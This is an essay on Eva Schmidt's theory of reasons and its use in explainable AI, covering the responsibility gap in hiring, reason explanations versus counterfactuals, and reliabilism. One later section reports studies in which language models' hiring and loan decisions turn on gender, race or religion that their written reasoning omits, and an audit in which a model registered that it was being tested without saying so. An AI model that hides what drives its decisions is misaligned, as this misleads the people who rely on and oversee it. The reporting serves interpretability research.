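# Eva Schmidt on reasons, AI explanations and justified trust

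## Schmidt's theory of reasons, 2017 to 2021

Eva Schmidt is a philosopher at TU Dortmund in Germany who studies what it takes to have a good reason for a belief or an action, and how such reasons justify beliefs and actions. Her TU Dortmund staff page, *Prof. Dr. Eva Schmidt*, lists her as professor of theoretical philosophy since 2025, after a junior professorship that began in 2019. She wrote her doctoral thesis on perceptual experience, and perception has stayed close to the centre of her theory of knowledge. She also belongs to Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, and is Values Chair of the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence.

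Schmidt's work on AI concerns opaque systems, whose users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot understand how the system gets from one to the other. Suppose a bank clerk's software recommends refusing a loan. The clerk can read the applicant's data and the recommendation, but even an engineer who printed out the millions of numbers that the software multiplies together might be unable to tell why it recommended refusal. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making such outputs or workings understandable to people, and researchers need some idea of what the clerk is missing. Schmidt approaches that question with a theory of reasons that she first developed for human beings.

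### Three ways to talk about a reason

Suppose Ana eats spinach because she wrongly thinks it is rich in iron. The supposed iron is her motivating reason, and it is a bad one. Spinach does contain a lot of folate, which her body needs. That fact counts in favour of eating it whether or not she has heard of folate, and philosophers call it a normative reason. If Ana once read about the folate on the packet and remembers it, she also possesses that reason, because it is available to her through her memory. It can then help justify her belief that spinach is good for her, even if it played no part in her decision to eat it. It could not do so if she had never learned about the folate.

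The spinach is not rich in iron, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing Ana's motivating reason is in such a case. Some, including Maria Alvarez, hold that only facts can be reasons, so Ana has at best an apparent one. Glock and Schmidt (2021), in *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations*, start from a more permissive view, on which a motivating reason is a possible fact that may or may not obtain. Their example is Derek Parfit's hotel guest, who sees smoke under the door and jumps from the window although there is no fire. On the permissive view, the guest's reason for jumping is that there is a fire.

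Reasons also interact with facts that are not themselves reasons for or against anything. Schmidt (2023), in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, borrows two terms for this from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, and her examples fit into a single scene. A cup looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. Then you notice that the lamp in the room gives red light. The cup's look now gives you no reason at all, so the lamp is a disabler. A friend tells you the cup is red, but this friend likes to tell tall tales. The friend's word still counts for something, only less, so the habit of telling tales is an attenuator. Neither the lamp nor the habit is evidence that the cup is some other colour. A receipt for a white cup would be. (In the same paper Schmidt argues that high stakes are attenuators as well.)

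### Putting reasons first

In *Possessing Epistemic Reasons* (2019), Schmidt defends a reasons-first view of justification, on which a belief's justification comes entirely from the epistemic reasons the believer possesses. An epistemic reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief in the way evidence does, not by making the belief pleasant or profitable to hold. Philosophers of action already judge whether an act is justified by the reasons for it, and Schmidt favours the view partly because she wants one theory for both acts and beliefs.

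Her running example comes from a companion chapter, *The Explanatory Merits of Reasons-First Epistemology* (Schmidt 2020). A man called Klaus walks into his sister Hiltrud's bedroom one evening, hears her snoring and concludes that she is asleep. His reason is that she is snoring. He possesses this reason because he hears her, and he forms his belief in response to it. If he had heard the snoring but based his belief on a horoscope predicting an early night for Hiltrud, he would have had a good reason for his belief without believing for that reason. Philosophers would call his belief justified *ex ante* but not *ex post*.

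Schmidt must also explain how Klaus comes to possess his reason. If he first has to believe, with justification, that Hiltrud is snoring, her account is circular, because it explains one justified belief by means of another. Bob Beddor pressed this objection against a similar view about evidence. Schmidt responds that some mental states supply reasons without needing justification themselves. She starts from what Mark Schroeder calls presentational attitudes, states that present something as being the case. These include belief but not imagining. Unlike belief, seeing, hearing, remembering an episode and rational intuition need no justification, because it makes no sense to ask whether Klaus is justified in hearing what he hears. Schmidt calls these states PANINIs, for "presentational attitudes not in need of justification". Klaus's hearing gives him the fact that Hiltrud is snoring, and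 this fact justifies his belief that she is asleep. As long as nothing he possesses rebuts it, that belief gives him a further reason, for instance to turn off the light.

Alex Byrne raised a different difficulty, about what conscious perception is for. People with blindsight have a blind area in their visual field but can still guess reliably about some of what is there. Philosophers have imagined a superblindsighter who doesn't need to guess because unconscious processing in her visual system produces beliefs directly, without any experience. If merely believing something were enough to possess it as a reason, she would possess reasons just as someone who sees consciously does, and conscious experience would add nothing.

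A third problem with a low bar for possession involves implicit bias. Schmidt imagines Sam comparing two job applicants, Ludwig and Louise. Sam's bias leads him to form after-the-fact beliefs about the applications, all of which favour Ludwig. If any belief is enough for possessing a reason, Sam has unopposed reasons to think Ludwig is the better candidate, and a reasons-first philosopher has to call his verdict justified.

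Schmidt answers both problems with what she calls epistemic rational capacities, which are capacities to be sensitive to reasons. People exercise one kind when they perceive or remember, picking up facts that they do not yet possess as reasons. They exercise the other kind whenever they believe something with justification, forming the belief in light of reasons they already possess. The superblindsighter exercises neither kind. Her belief is the kind of state that needs a supporting reason, and from her perspective there is none. Sam doesn't exercise a rational capacity in holding his biased beliefs either, so he doesn't come to possess any reasons through them.

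Schmidt concedes that reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, have a reply to the case of Sam. Sam's bias is not a reliable process, so the case counts against a low bar for possessing reasons but does not favor her alternative over reliabilism. On superblindsight, she admits that many philosophers have the opposite intuition, that a reliably true belief is good enough. She describes the two sides as at an impasse and does not expect intuitions to settle it.

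### The case for starting with knowledge

Her 2020 chapter tries to get past the impasse by comparing what the rival theories can explain. Since Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), knowledge-first philosophers have treated knowledge as the basic notion and explained evidence and justification in terms of it. Williamson and Byrne hold that perceiving is a way of knowing. For them, Klaus's hearing that Hiltrud is snoring is his knowledge that she is snoring.

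Schmidt argues against them with the case of Blaus, a version of Klaus whose auditory system skips the experience and delivers the true belief directly. If hearing is only one more way of knowing, Blaus is no worse off than Klaus, and the sound of the snoring makes no epistemic difference. She also argues that if an experience is a kind of belief, we should be able to ask whether Klaus already has justification for it just before it occurs. But it seems arbitrary whether he would acquire that justification when the sound reaches his eardrums, when he is standing outside the door, or when Hiltrud starts to snore. Schmidt concludes that the question has no answer because experiences are not beliefs.

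Schmidt acknowledges that Clayton Littlejohn's version of knowledge-first is harder to argue against. He holds that perception gives us knowledge, but not by giving us reasons. In *How and Why Knowledge is First*, Littlejohn (2017) sets three demands on anything that could put a reason in someone's possession. It must connect the person to the fact by more than accident, give them the authority to reason from that fact, and involve concepts, because facts are general. He illustrates the first demand with Agnes, who is plugged into a machine that gives her an experience of her brother graduating. By coincidence, he is crossing the stage at that very moment. Agnes smiles, and her belief that he is graduating is true. But the fact that he is graduating can't be her reason for smiling, because she is cut off from the event. Littlejohn argues that knowledge meets all three demands and perception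 does not.

Littlejohn's main argument is that we perceive only particular things. You can see a particular bird, but the fact that it is a cardinal places it in a class with other birds, and facts of that kind don't reflect light into your eyes. Some process in the perceiver may turn the thing seen into an experience with the content "that is a cardinal". But we can imagine a creature in which the same process leads directly to the belief, without that experience. Littlejohn argues that this creature would know everything we know, so the content of experience cannot be essential to perceptual knowledge. His argument depends on the view that perception is fundamentally a relation to particular things, which he leaves others to defend.

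Schmidt replies that a world of bare particulars could not count in favour of anything, so nothing would make it correct to classify the bird one way rather than another. She holds that perception does present facts, but that the perceiver need not have the concepts to describe them. This is also why nobody can be asked to justify a perception. People can use concepts for good or bad reasons, but circumstances simply trigger their perceptual capacities.

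She also objects to Littlejohn's account of justification, on which a belief is justified to the extent that it can provide reasons for further responses. She thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards, since the premises of an argument can support its conclusion because they are acceptable, and nobody thinks they become acceptable by supporting it. She adds that the account would need two theories of justification where one would do, because acts would be justified by the reasons for them and beliefs by the reasons they provide.

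The objection about justification is the better of the two. The reply about particulars shows only that Littlejohn needs to explain how classification can be correct, not that he can't. The creature he imagines, which goes directly from thing to belief, is much like Blaus. Littlejohn sees no disadvantage in forming beliefs this way, but Schmidt thinks Blaus has an obvious one. He finds himself believing that his sister is snoring and cannot tell whether this is something to reason from or a stray thought he is stuck with. Whether that matters depends on whether justification has to be visible from the believer's own point of view, and Schmidt and Littlejohn start from different assumptions about that.

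The chapter doesn't discuss AI, but readers who know Schmidt's later work may notice that Blaus's relation to his own hearing is somewhat like the clerk's relation to the loan software. Each has an output that may well be reliable but can't see what supports it. The likeness is loose, since the clerk can at least look up the software's track record.

### Reasons that are not just premises

In *Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart* (2021), Schmidt denies that a normative reason can be defined as a premise of good reasoning. She uses a case that Kietzmann (2023) quotes at length in *Why reasons and reasoning don't come apart*. Every year Peter gives his husband Bob ten red roses on their wedding anniversary, and otherwise neither cares about flowers. The night before the anniversary, Peter gets very drunk. He wakes up having forgotten the date, but finds himself intending to go to the florist's.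 To explain this intention, he infers, correctly, that it must be their anniversary. So he decides to give Bob ten roses, and does.

Every step of Peter's reasoning is sound. If reasons were premises of sound reasoning, his intention to visit the florist would be a reason for him to give Bob roses, but it plainly isn't. Peter infers from his intention what day it is, and the day is the reason for the roses.

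Christian Kietzmann, who defends the premise view, answers that Peter's reasoning combines two patterns, one aimed at a true belief about the date and the other at acting well. On his view, a premise counts as a practical reason only within a practical pattern. Schmidt anticipated this reply. She describes a combat pilot who concludes, in a single piece of reasoning, that she will bomb a munitions factory and that this will destroy a nearby school. The pilot ends up with both an intention and a belief about a side effect, so her reasoning seems to be practical and theoretical at once. Kietzmann replies that the part about the school still aims at truth, even if she reasons about it in order to decide what to do.

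That seems a fair answer to the pilot case, though it saves the premise view by adding to it. He has to add more for another of Schmidt's cases, in which one reliable website forecasts a white Christmas and another forecasts none. Haya rightly suspends judgment, but neither forecast alone is a reason to do so. Kietzmann concludes that the reason must be the whole set of premises.

Schmidt's underlying point does not depend on who is right in this exchange. In *Comment on Logins*, Schmidt (2024) writes that people can reason well from facts that merely indicate what they ought to do, not only from facts that make it the case that they ought to do it. She thinks a fact that explains why you ought to act can almost always serve as a premise too, apart from odd cases such as a surprise party, which stops being a surprise once you reason from it.

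In their joint paper, Schmidt and Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher in Zurich, argue that goals can be reasons for action. Someone may run to the bus stop in order to catch the bus, though catching the bus is not yet a fact. They argue that rules and other normative facts can also be reasons. For example, a girl called Julie puts her shoes in the cabinet because that is the rule at her daycare, although she would rather drop them on the floor. A reason explanation, which cites the motivating reasons behind an action, may therefore mention a fact, a goal or a rule. In 2022, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues asked whether such explanations could be made to fit AI systems.

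### Justification, knowledge and understanding

Schmidt's 2020 chapter defines two of the three notions, justified belief and knowledge. You justifiably believe something when the reasons you possess favour it on balance and you believe it by exercising your rational capacities. A justified belief can be false. To know something, you must have sufficient reasons, and your belief must be true because you responded competently to those reasons. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief, but it is true by luck, so they do not know the time.

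Understanding something, in the ordinary sense, means grasping why it is so or how it works. Understanding comes in degrees, and someone who has it can usually say what would have made a difference. A patient can know from a good doctor that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how. Likewise, the bank clerk can know that the software recommended refusing the loan without understanding why.

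## Explanations that state a system's reasons, 2017 to 2022

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the bank clerk most needs to know the loan software's motivating reasons, more than other things an engineer could explain, such as how often it is right or which numbers it multiplied together. Schmidt is an equal author of the paper with Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel and Timo Speith of Saarland University. They write about decision support systems, which recommend a decision that a human then makes.

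### Someone to hold responsible

Their argument starts from blame. Suppose a company lets software screen its job applicants with no human involved, and the software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If Herbert, the human resources manager, had rejected her on those grounds, she could blame him and perhaps take him to court. But it may be that no person rejected her. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. The authors want to close it partly because people who face blame have an incentive to be careful. They also think justice requires it, because people built and chose the software that harmed April. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, she should be able to demand that someone accept responsibility.

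She could try blaming the developers, or whoever bought the system. But they may have tested it and found nothing wrong, because the bias appears only for a rare combination of race and gender. The system may even be the least biased one anyone could have built. The authors conclude that a human should often make the final decision, though they allow exceptions, such as self-driving cars that leave no time for a handover.

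On a common view in moral philosophy, Herbert is directly responsible for an act only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, so approving the software's recommendation is not enough. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes the neighbour through a freak fault knows that she is turning on the light, but has no way of knowing that she is electrocuting anyone. Likewise, if Herbert follows an accredited system with a hidden bias, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He would know if an explanation cited her race and gender. Even an explanation that cited her college, hobbies and zip code might make him suspicious if he noticed that the college was historically Black. He could then check how the system rates similar candidates.

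Schmidt alone gives a shorter version of this argument in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, where she leaves open which kind of explanation would work. The joint paper answers that question by considering what happens when Herbert and the system disagree.

### Herbert's dilemma

In this version of the case, Herbert has read the ten best applications and put April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good reasons to shortlist her, but not strong enough for him to ignore a contrary opinion. The system leaves her out of its top three. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable, though Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases. This one may be biased against women of colour, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, in which people with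 exactly April's mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

Herbert cannot tell which of these is true, so the authors say his choice will be arbitrary either way. He can't base it on his goals either. Even if he wanted to damage the company, he would not know whether excluding April would help.

The authors conclude that keeping a human in charge of an unexplained system leads to a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, its recommendation makes no difference to his decision. If they disagree and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation might improve his decision. But without an explanation he doesn't know what he is doing when he accepts or rejects it, so he can't bear responsibility for the decision, which was the reason for involving him.

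The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because if Herbert's reasons are inconclusive, agreement from an independent source could rightly make him more confident and save him a round of interviews. But the argument depends mainly on the second half.

Herbert could go with whichever of them has the better track record, and the authors concede in a footnote that this sometimes helps. They reply that the two records will often be equally good or bad, and that for tasks like hiring it can be hard to establish a record at all. A company rarely finds out how the people it turned down would have done. They could have added that a track record doesn't help with discrimination. It may tell Herbert which of them to believe about April's suitability, but not whether he would be wronging her by following the system this time. In the first version of the case, he didn't know about the bias because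 he relied on the system's good standing.

Others doubt that one side in a disagreement is always right. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because similar patients did best on it. The doctor has heard about the patient's bad experiences with such drugs and prefers close monitoring, and medical guidelines don't settle the matter. Pozzi and colleagues criticise blanket rules that tell doctors to defer to the system, overrule it or ask a second doctor. They point out that both sides may be wrong, or both partly right. Herbert's case, as described, leaves out these possibilities, but the remedy proposed for it can accommodate them, since someone who knows the system's reasons can accept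 some and reject others.

A more radical alternative is to use the system for a different task. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against uses of AI that reduce people to checking its outputs. On this view, what matters is that someone can explain the decision, and people can explain decisions made with help from an opaque system, provided the system has the right role. Herbert might, for instance, use software to find missing documents but not to rank anybody. That avoids the dilemma but gives up whatever a good ranking would have added.

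### What the explanation has to contain

Schmidt and her co-authors want explanations to give a system's motivating reasons rather than normative ones, because systems make mistakes. If the software rejected April because of a wrong date in her file, Herbert needs to know about that date, not about good reasons someone might have had for rejecting her. The explanation should give the few considerations that mattered most, whether each counted for or against her, and their weights. It should also include the facts that modified those reasons, for example by disabling or attenuating them. Herbert could then ask for more detail. They leave it to psychologists and others to work out how many reasons people can use, and expect the answer to depend on what the person already knows and wants.

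From all this, Herbert can tell what kind of disagreement he has with the system. In a disagreement of fact, they have different information. He may believe that April has more relevant experience than the others, while the system records her as having less, and he can check which is correct. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same facts but treat them differently. Both have April's grades and languages, but the system counts the combination against her because people with that combination tend to leave.

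Herbert can learn that the system relies on this pattern without learning whether the pattern is real. Oh and Jin (2026) make a similar point about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Even if an explanation correctly identifies what a model relies on, and the model predicts well, the world may not work the way the model does. Herbert would still need evidence from outside the system about why people leave.

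The most complicated example in the paper borrows from the American college admissions scandal of 2019. Both Herbert and the system know that Yale accepted April after her mother bribed the school. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, so her Yale degree no longer counts in her favour, and also as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who in the example has a low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts. But he thinks the bribe is a reason to hire her, because a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company.

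Now suppose Herbert gets a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have altered the outcome: the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. This is true, but he doesn't learn from it whether the bribe disabled another reason, counted against April directly, or both. He agrees with the system about the first and disagrees about the second, so he can't tell how far they differ.

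Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system shortlists anyone with at least 7 points and that April's other qualifications are worth 5. Let Y be 1 if she went to Yale and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if there was a bribe and 0 if not. If the bribe only disables the degree, her score might be 5 + 3Y(1 − B). If it only counts against her, her score might be 5 + 3Y − 3B. Both formulas give April 5 points with the bribe and 8 without it, so the same counterfactual is true of both. But an applicant with the same other qualifications whose mother offered a bribe and who never went to Yale would get 5 points from the first formula and 2 from the second. Herbert could therefore work out the bribe's role by asking for more counterfactuals. The authors claim only that this takes extra work, which seems right.

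### In what sense software has reasons

This assumes that software has motivating reasons. A person's motivating reasons seem to that person to favour the action, but the hiring system may have no point of view. The authors therefore use the term in a looser, functional sense, in which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. They treat reasoning the same way, following the philosopher Paul Boghossian's discussion of inference. They are willing to say that a system reasons if it is disposed to give certain recommendations when it has certain information.

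Finding these reasons is another matter, and the authors describe three obstacles:

- There may be no decision process of the relevant kind. The system may be like someone who can ride a bicycle without following any rules that they could state.
- There may be such a process, but spread across so many artificial neurons that nobody can get at it.
- People might get at the process and still not understand it, because it has too many dimensions or uses concepts too unlike ours.

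They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also only roughly approximate something far more complicated, but are still useful. A simpler account can approximate a system's complex reasons, and if the system has no reasons, an outsider can still interpret its behaviour methodically.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with people. There is a practical difference. A manager who tells April that she lacked experience will find it awkward to hire someone with even less experience next month, so giving the reason somewhat constrains the manager's later decisions. An approximation of a hiring system has no such effect on the system's later decisions.

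The authors take LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, as their model for the technical side. To explain one output, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records what the system does with each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model may be very wrong about other inputs, but it shows which features mattered near this one. For example, if LIME highlights the long neck in a picture that the system labelled "giraffe", the system has used a relevant feature, but if it highlights the snow in a picture labelled "wolf", the system has relied on the wrong one.

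The paper treats LIME's output as raw material for a reason explanation. It suggests building a simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations for similar inputs and whose workings allow us to credit it with reasons. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt had made a similar suggestion in 2017. The simpler system would have to do more than LIME usually does, because LIME's simple model is normally a weighted sum, which cannot represent disablers. The second formula for April's score is a weighted sum, but the first is not, since it multiplies Y by (1 − B).

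The proposal also contains a tension. Under it, a reason explanation should cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation and should not be a confabulation, but a simple model can match a system's behaviour near April's application while using different information, such as her zip code where the system used her college. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that one output almost always has many possible explanations, and that any explanation a human can understand will be only approximately correct. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explainable AI has had to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. If a system has no decision process of the relevant kind, it isn't clear what would make one of the competing explanations the right one.

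Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Baum and colleagues, and to Zerilli, who also defends reason explanations for AI. Some philosophers think motivating reasons depend on an agent's causal or dispositional states. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. Others think a reason explanation shows how a decision looks good from the decider's perspective. That requires a decider with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and someone who can accurately answer further questions about why they thought the decision was good. Graff finds neither in AI, recommends causal explanations instead, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on systems too much.

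Baum and colleagues can answer part of this by pointing to their looser sense of "reason". They can still use it to distinguish a disabler from a reason against, because that difference shows up in behaviour, as it does in April's scores. But then their reason explanations are hard to tell apart from well-organised causal explanations. Graff's warning about over-reliance also still applies, since Herbert may not know that Baum and colleagues use the ordinary word "reason" in an unusual way.

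In the abstract of their talk *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum, Speith and Maximilian Schlüter later defend a bolder-sounding claim, that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the observation that people use such systems because of how well they work, and they promise to answer four objections, which the abstract doesn't name. The 2022 paper suggests how the argument might go, since it describes a system that works well as one that responds to facts that are normative reasons across many situations, not by luck. That would explain why citing those facts is informative, but it would not show that anything counts as a reason from the system's own perspective.

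### What happened to rational capacities

The functional sense of "reason" is much less demanding than Schmidt's own theory of reasons for people. In 2019 she argued that possessing a reason takes a rational capacity, which neither the superblindsighter nor Sam, in his biased beliefs, exercises. The 2022 paper requires only that information play the right role in producing an output. By that standard, the unconscious processing behind the superblindsighter's beliefs might well qualify. This comparison is an inference from the two papers and does not appear in the second.

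The papers are compatible. In 2019 Schmidt asked which reasons can justify a belief, while the 2022 paper is mainly about which considerations led to an output, however bad they were. But the later paper also counts a system as having normative reasons "available" when its data fit the facts and support its recommendation. Schmidt had argued that for a person, merely having the information in one's head is not enough. So it doesn't follow that the hiring system is justified in rejecting April in the way that Klaus is justified in believing that his sister is asleep.

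Still, her earlier theory suggests a good reason to want the explanation. Herbert has the capacities that the system may lack. If he reads in the explanation that April has less experience than he thought, and confirms it, he possesses that reason himself. His decision can then be justified by the ordinary standard, whatever we conclude about the software.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

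The explanation can do this for Herbert only if it is faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the output. Today's language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make faithful explanations easy to provide. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reasoning mentions what drives the models' decisions.

The researchers gave seven models three tasks, one of which was very close to Herbert's. In that task, each model read résumés, 1,336 in all, along with a job description, and decided whether to interview each candidate. Another language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, based on a small sample of the inputs. For each attribute, the researchers produced pairs of applications meant to differ only in that attribute, for example by changing a first name and the pronouns. A model's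 answer can flip by chance, so they counted the flips in each direction and looked for a significant imbalance. They called an influence unverbalized if the model cited the attribute as a justification in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where its decision flipped.

Five of the seven models had unverbalized gender effects in hiring, all in favour of women, and five had unverbalized effects in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names. Most of the effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. They run in the opposite direction to the bias in April's case, but a manager who read the models' reasoning would still usually have missed them.

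In the loan task, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, reasoning that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped. A clerk who disagreed with the rejection would be misled into thinking there was a disagreement of relation about how much debt matters, and would argue about debt rather than religion.

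Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and never classified an open one as secret. One weakness is that some pairs may differ in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate attributes. Another is that the hiring task used only a software engineering job. The models date from 2025 and varied widely, with Grok 4.1 Fast mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6 percent.

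The experiment is a strong reason not to accept a model's own account as a reason explanation. It counts less against the 2022 proposal to build the explanation from outside, by studying how the system behaves. Under that proposal, Herbert would compare near-identical applicants if he were suspicious. But he would need many comparisons to find a 3-point effect, and someone would have to think of testing for it.

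Reading the model's internal activity might get around this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn the numbers inside the original into a text description, and a second copy to turn the description back into numbers. The pair is scored on how closely the second set of numbers matches the first. This doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

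Jack Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work towards research that can help safety work within 18 months. One reason is a worry that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

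Translating the system's internal activity into text would give Herbert only part of the explanation he needs. Such descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. But if they showed that a hiring system had registered April's gender, Herbert still wouldn't know whether it affected the recommendation or, if so, whether it counted against her or changed the weight of something else.

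## Trust, reliability and evidence about individuals, 2021 to 2025

If Herbert can get only part of an explanation, he might ask whether he needs one at all. People take painkillers and board aircraft without knowing how they work, because both have a good record. An opaque system with an equally good record may seem to deserve the same trust.

### Reliance and trust

If you rely on your alarm clock to wake you and it fails, you may be annoyed. If a friend promised to wake you and forgot, you may also feel let down. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that trust is reliance plus some further attitude, such as an expectation of goodwill. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, instead define trust in AI as psychological confidence that comes from understanding, familiarity or perceived competence, and reliance as practical dependence on a system that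 performs consistently and whose outputs people can check. On either definition, trust is something a person has, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever the person might trust, so a patient can trust a useless app or distrust an excellent one.

Schmidt is more interested in reasonable trust than in trust as such. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen), she says that a user can reasonably trust an autonomous AI system only if it is trustworthy and the user is in a position to know this. The system is trustworthy for that user only if it shares the user's goal and pursues it competently, using the information relevant in the context. For example, if Herbert wants to hire the best engineer, software that is very good at finding people who will accept low pay is not trustworthy for him.

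In 2022 she published a German book chapter, which TU Dortmund lists under a title that translates as "How can we trust autonomous AI systems? The role of reason explanations". Her conditions in the interview suggest that an explanation giving the system's reasons could help Herbert decide whether to trust it, because it would tell him what information the system had used and might reveal that the system was pursuing a different goal from his.

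Such an explanation may rightly make him trust the system less. Matthias Jakobs gives an example in the Lamarr Institute's *Why AI needs to be explainable*. A neural network could tell very accurately whether a photo showed a train, but when researchers checked which parts of the pictures it was using, they found that it had learned to recognise rails. It might therefore report a train on an empty track, so anyone who had trusted it because of its accuracy now had a good reason to stop.

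Raising trust is therefore a poor aim for explainable AI. *What do we want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), which Schmidt wrote with Markus Langer and six others, offers a broader model. An explanation method supplies information that improves someone's understanding, and better understanding helps satisfy what that person wants from the system. The people concerned fall into five classes, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They want different things. April wants fair treatment, while a developer may want to know whether the system would work in another company.

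*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies the model to the construction industry, quotes Langer and his co-authors as saying that stakeholders also "want to know or be able to assess" whether a system meets a given demand. A hiring system could be fair without April having any way to find out. Explaining the system would not make it fairer, but it could help her assess whether it is fair.

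In the interview, Schmidt applies similar thinking to a judge who receives a high risk score for a convicted person and is considering a harsher sentence. She thinks the judge needs to understand why the system gave that score, because some such systems give people of colour harsher scores than white people. She also expects a doctor and a patient to need different explanations, since someone who knows more about medicine, or about how AI works, can connect an explanation with more of what they already know. She regards trust as only one consideration among many, alongside fairness, legality, human rights and whether people can still decide responsibly.

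### The case for reliability without explanation

The strongest opposition to all this comes from computational reliabilism, the view that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if there are good indicators that the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone understands it. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend it for medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They begin with an argument against explanation methods. Suppose one algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second indicates that the first used the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor may find this explanation appealing, but still needs a reason to believe that it describes what the first algorithm did. The second algorithm may be opaque too, in which case it would also need to be explained.

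This proves less than they want. An explanatory model can be simple enough to read, as LIME's weighted sum usually is. It may not match the original system, but people can test that by changing the inputs and comparing the results. Such tests are a way of establishing reliability, however, so defenders of explanation also need the kind of evidence that reliabilists recommend.

According to Durán and Jongsma, a reliable output justifies a belief, for instance that a mole is cancerous, but the doctor must still deliberate about what would be good for the patient before acting on it.

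Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to algorithms across the sciences. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, and Durán means a propensity to do so, not merely a good record so far. Researchers can find evidence of this propensity in three places:

- The technical performance of the algorithm, including how its developers tested it, handled its data and dealt with errors. The Therac-25 radiation machine, whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses, would have failed here.
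- Its connection to scientific practice, which includes the concepts and theories built into it and the expertise of the people who made it.
- Its reception by scientific and other communities, who debate its results and try to replicate them.

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and an algorithm may be reliable only in one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

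The second kind of indicator matters most in Durán's main example. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone could justifiably believe on this basis that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

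That is surely the right verdict, but it brings reliabilism closer to Schmidt. The network's record of success alone would have counted in its favour. To see what is wrong with the network, one has to know that it relies on facial features and ask whether those are relevant. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanation methods could use them to show that an algorithm ignores what matters scientifically. The remaining disagreement is whether the user needs this information for each output or whether it is enough that competent people examined the system beforehand.

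### When to defer

Even a user who accepts that a system is reliable has to decide what to do with their own opinion. One option is to discard it. In an invented example, a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, the user does so 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on an average of 34, with the system right on 27 and the user right on 7. If the user can't tell which 7 those are, overruling the system will on average make their answers less accurate.

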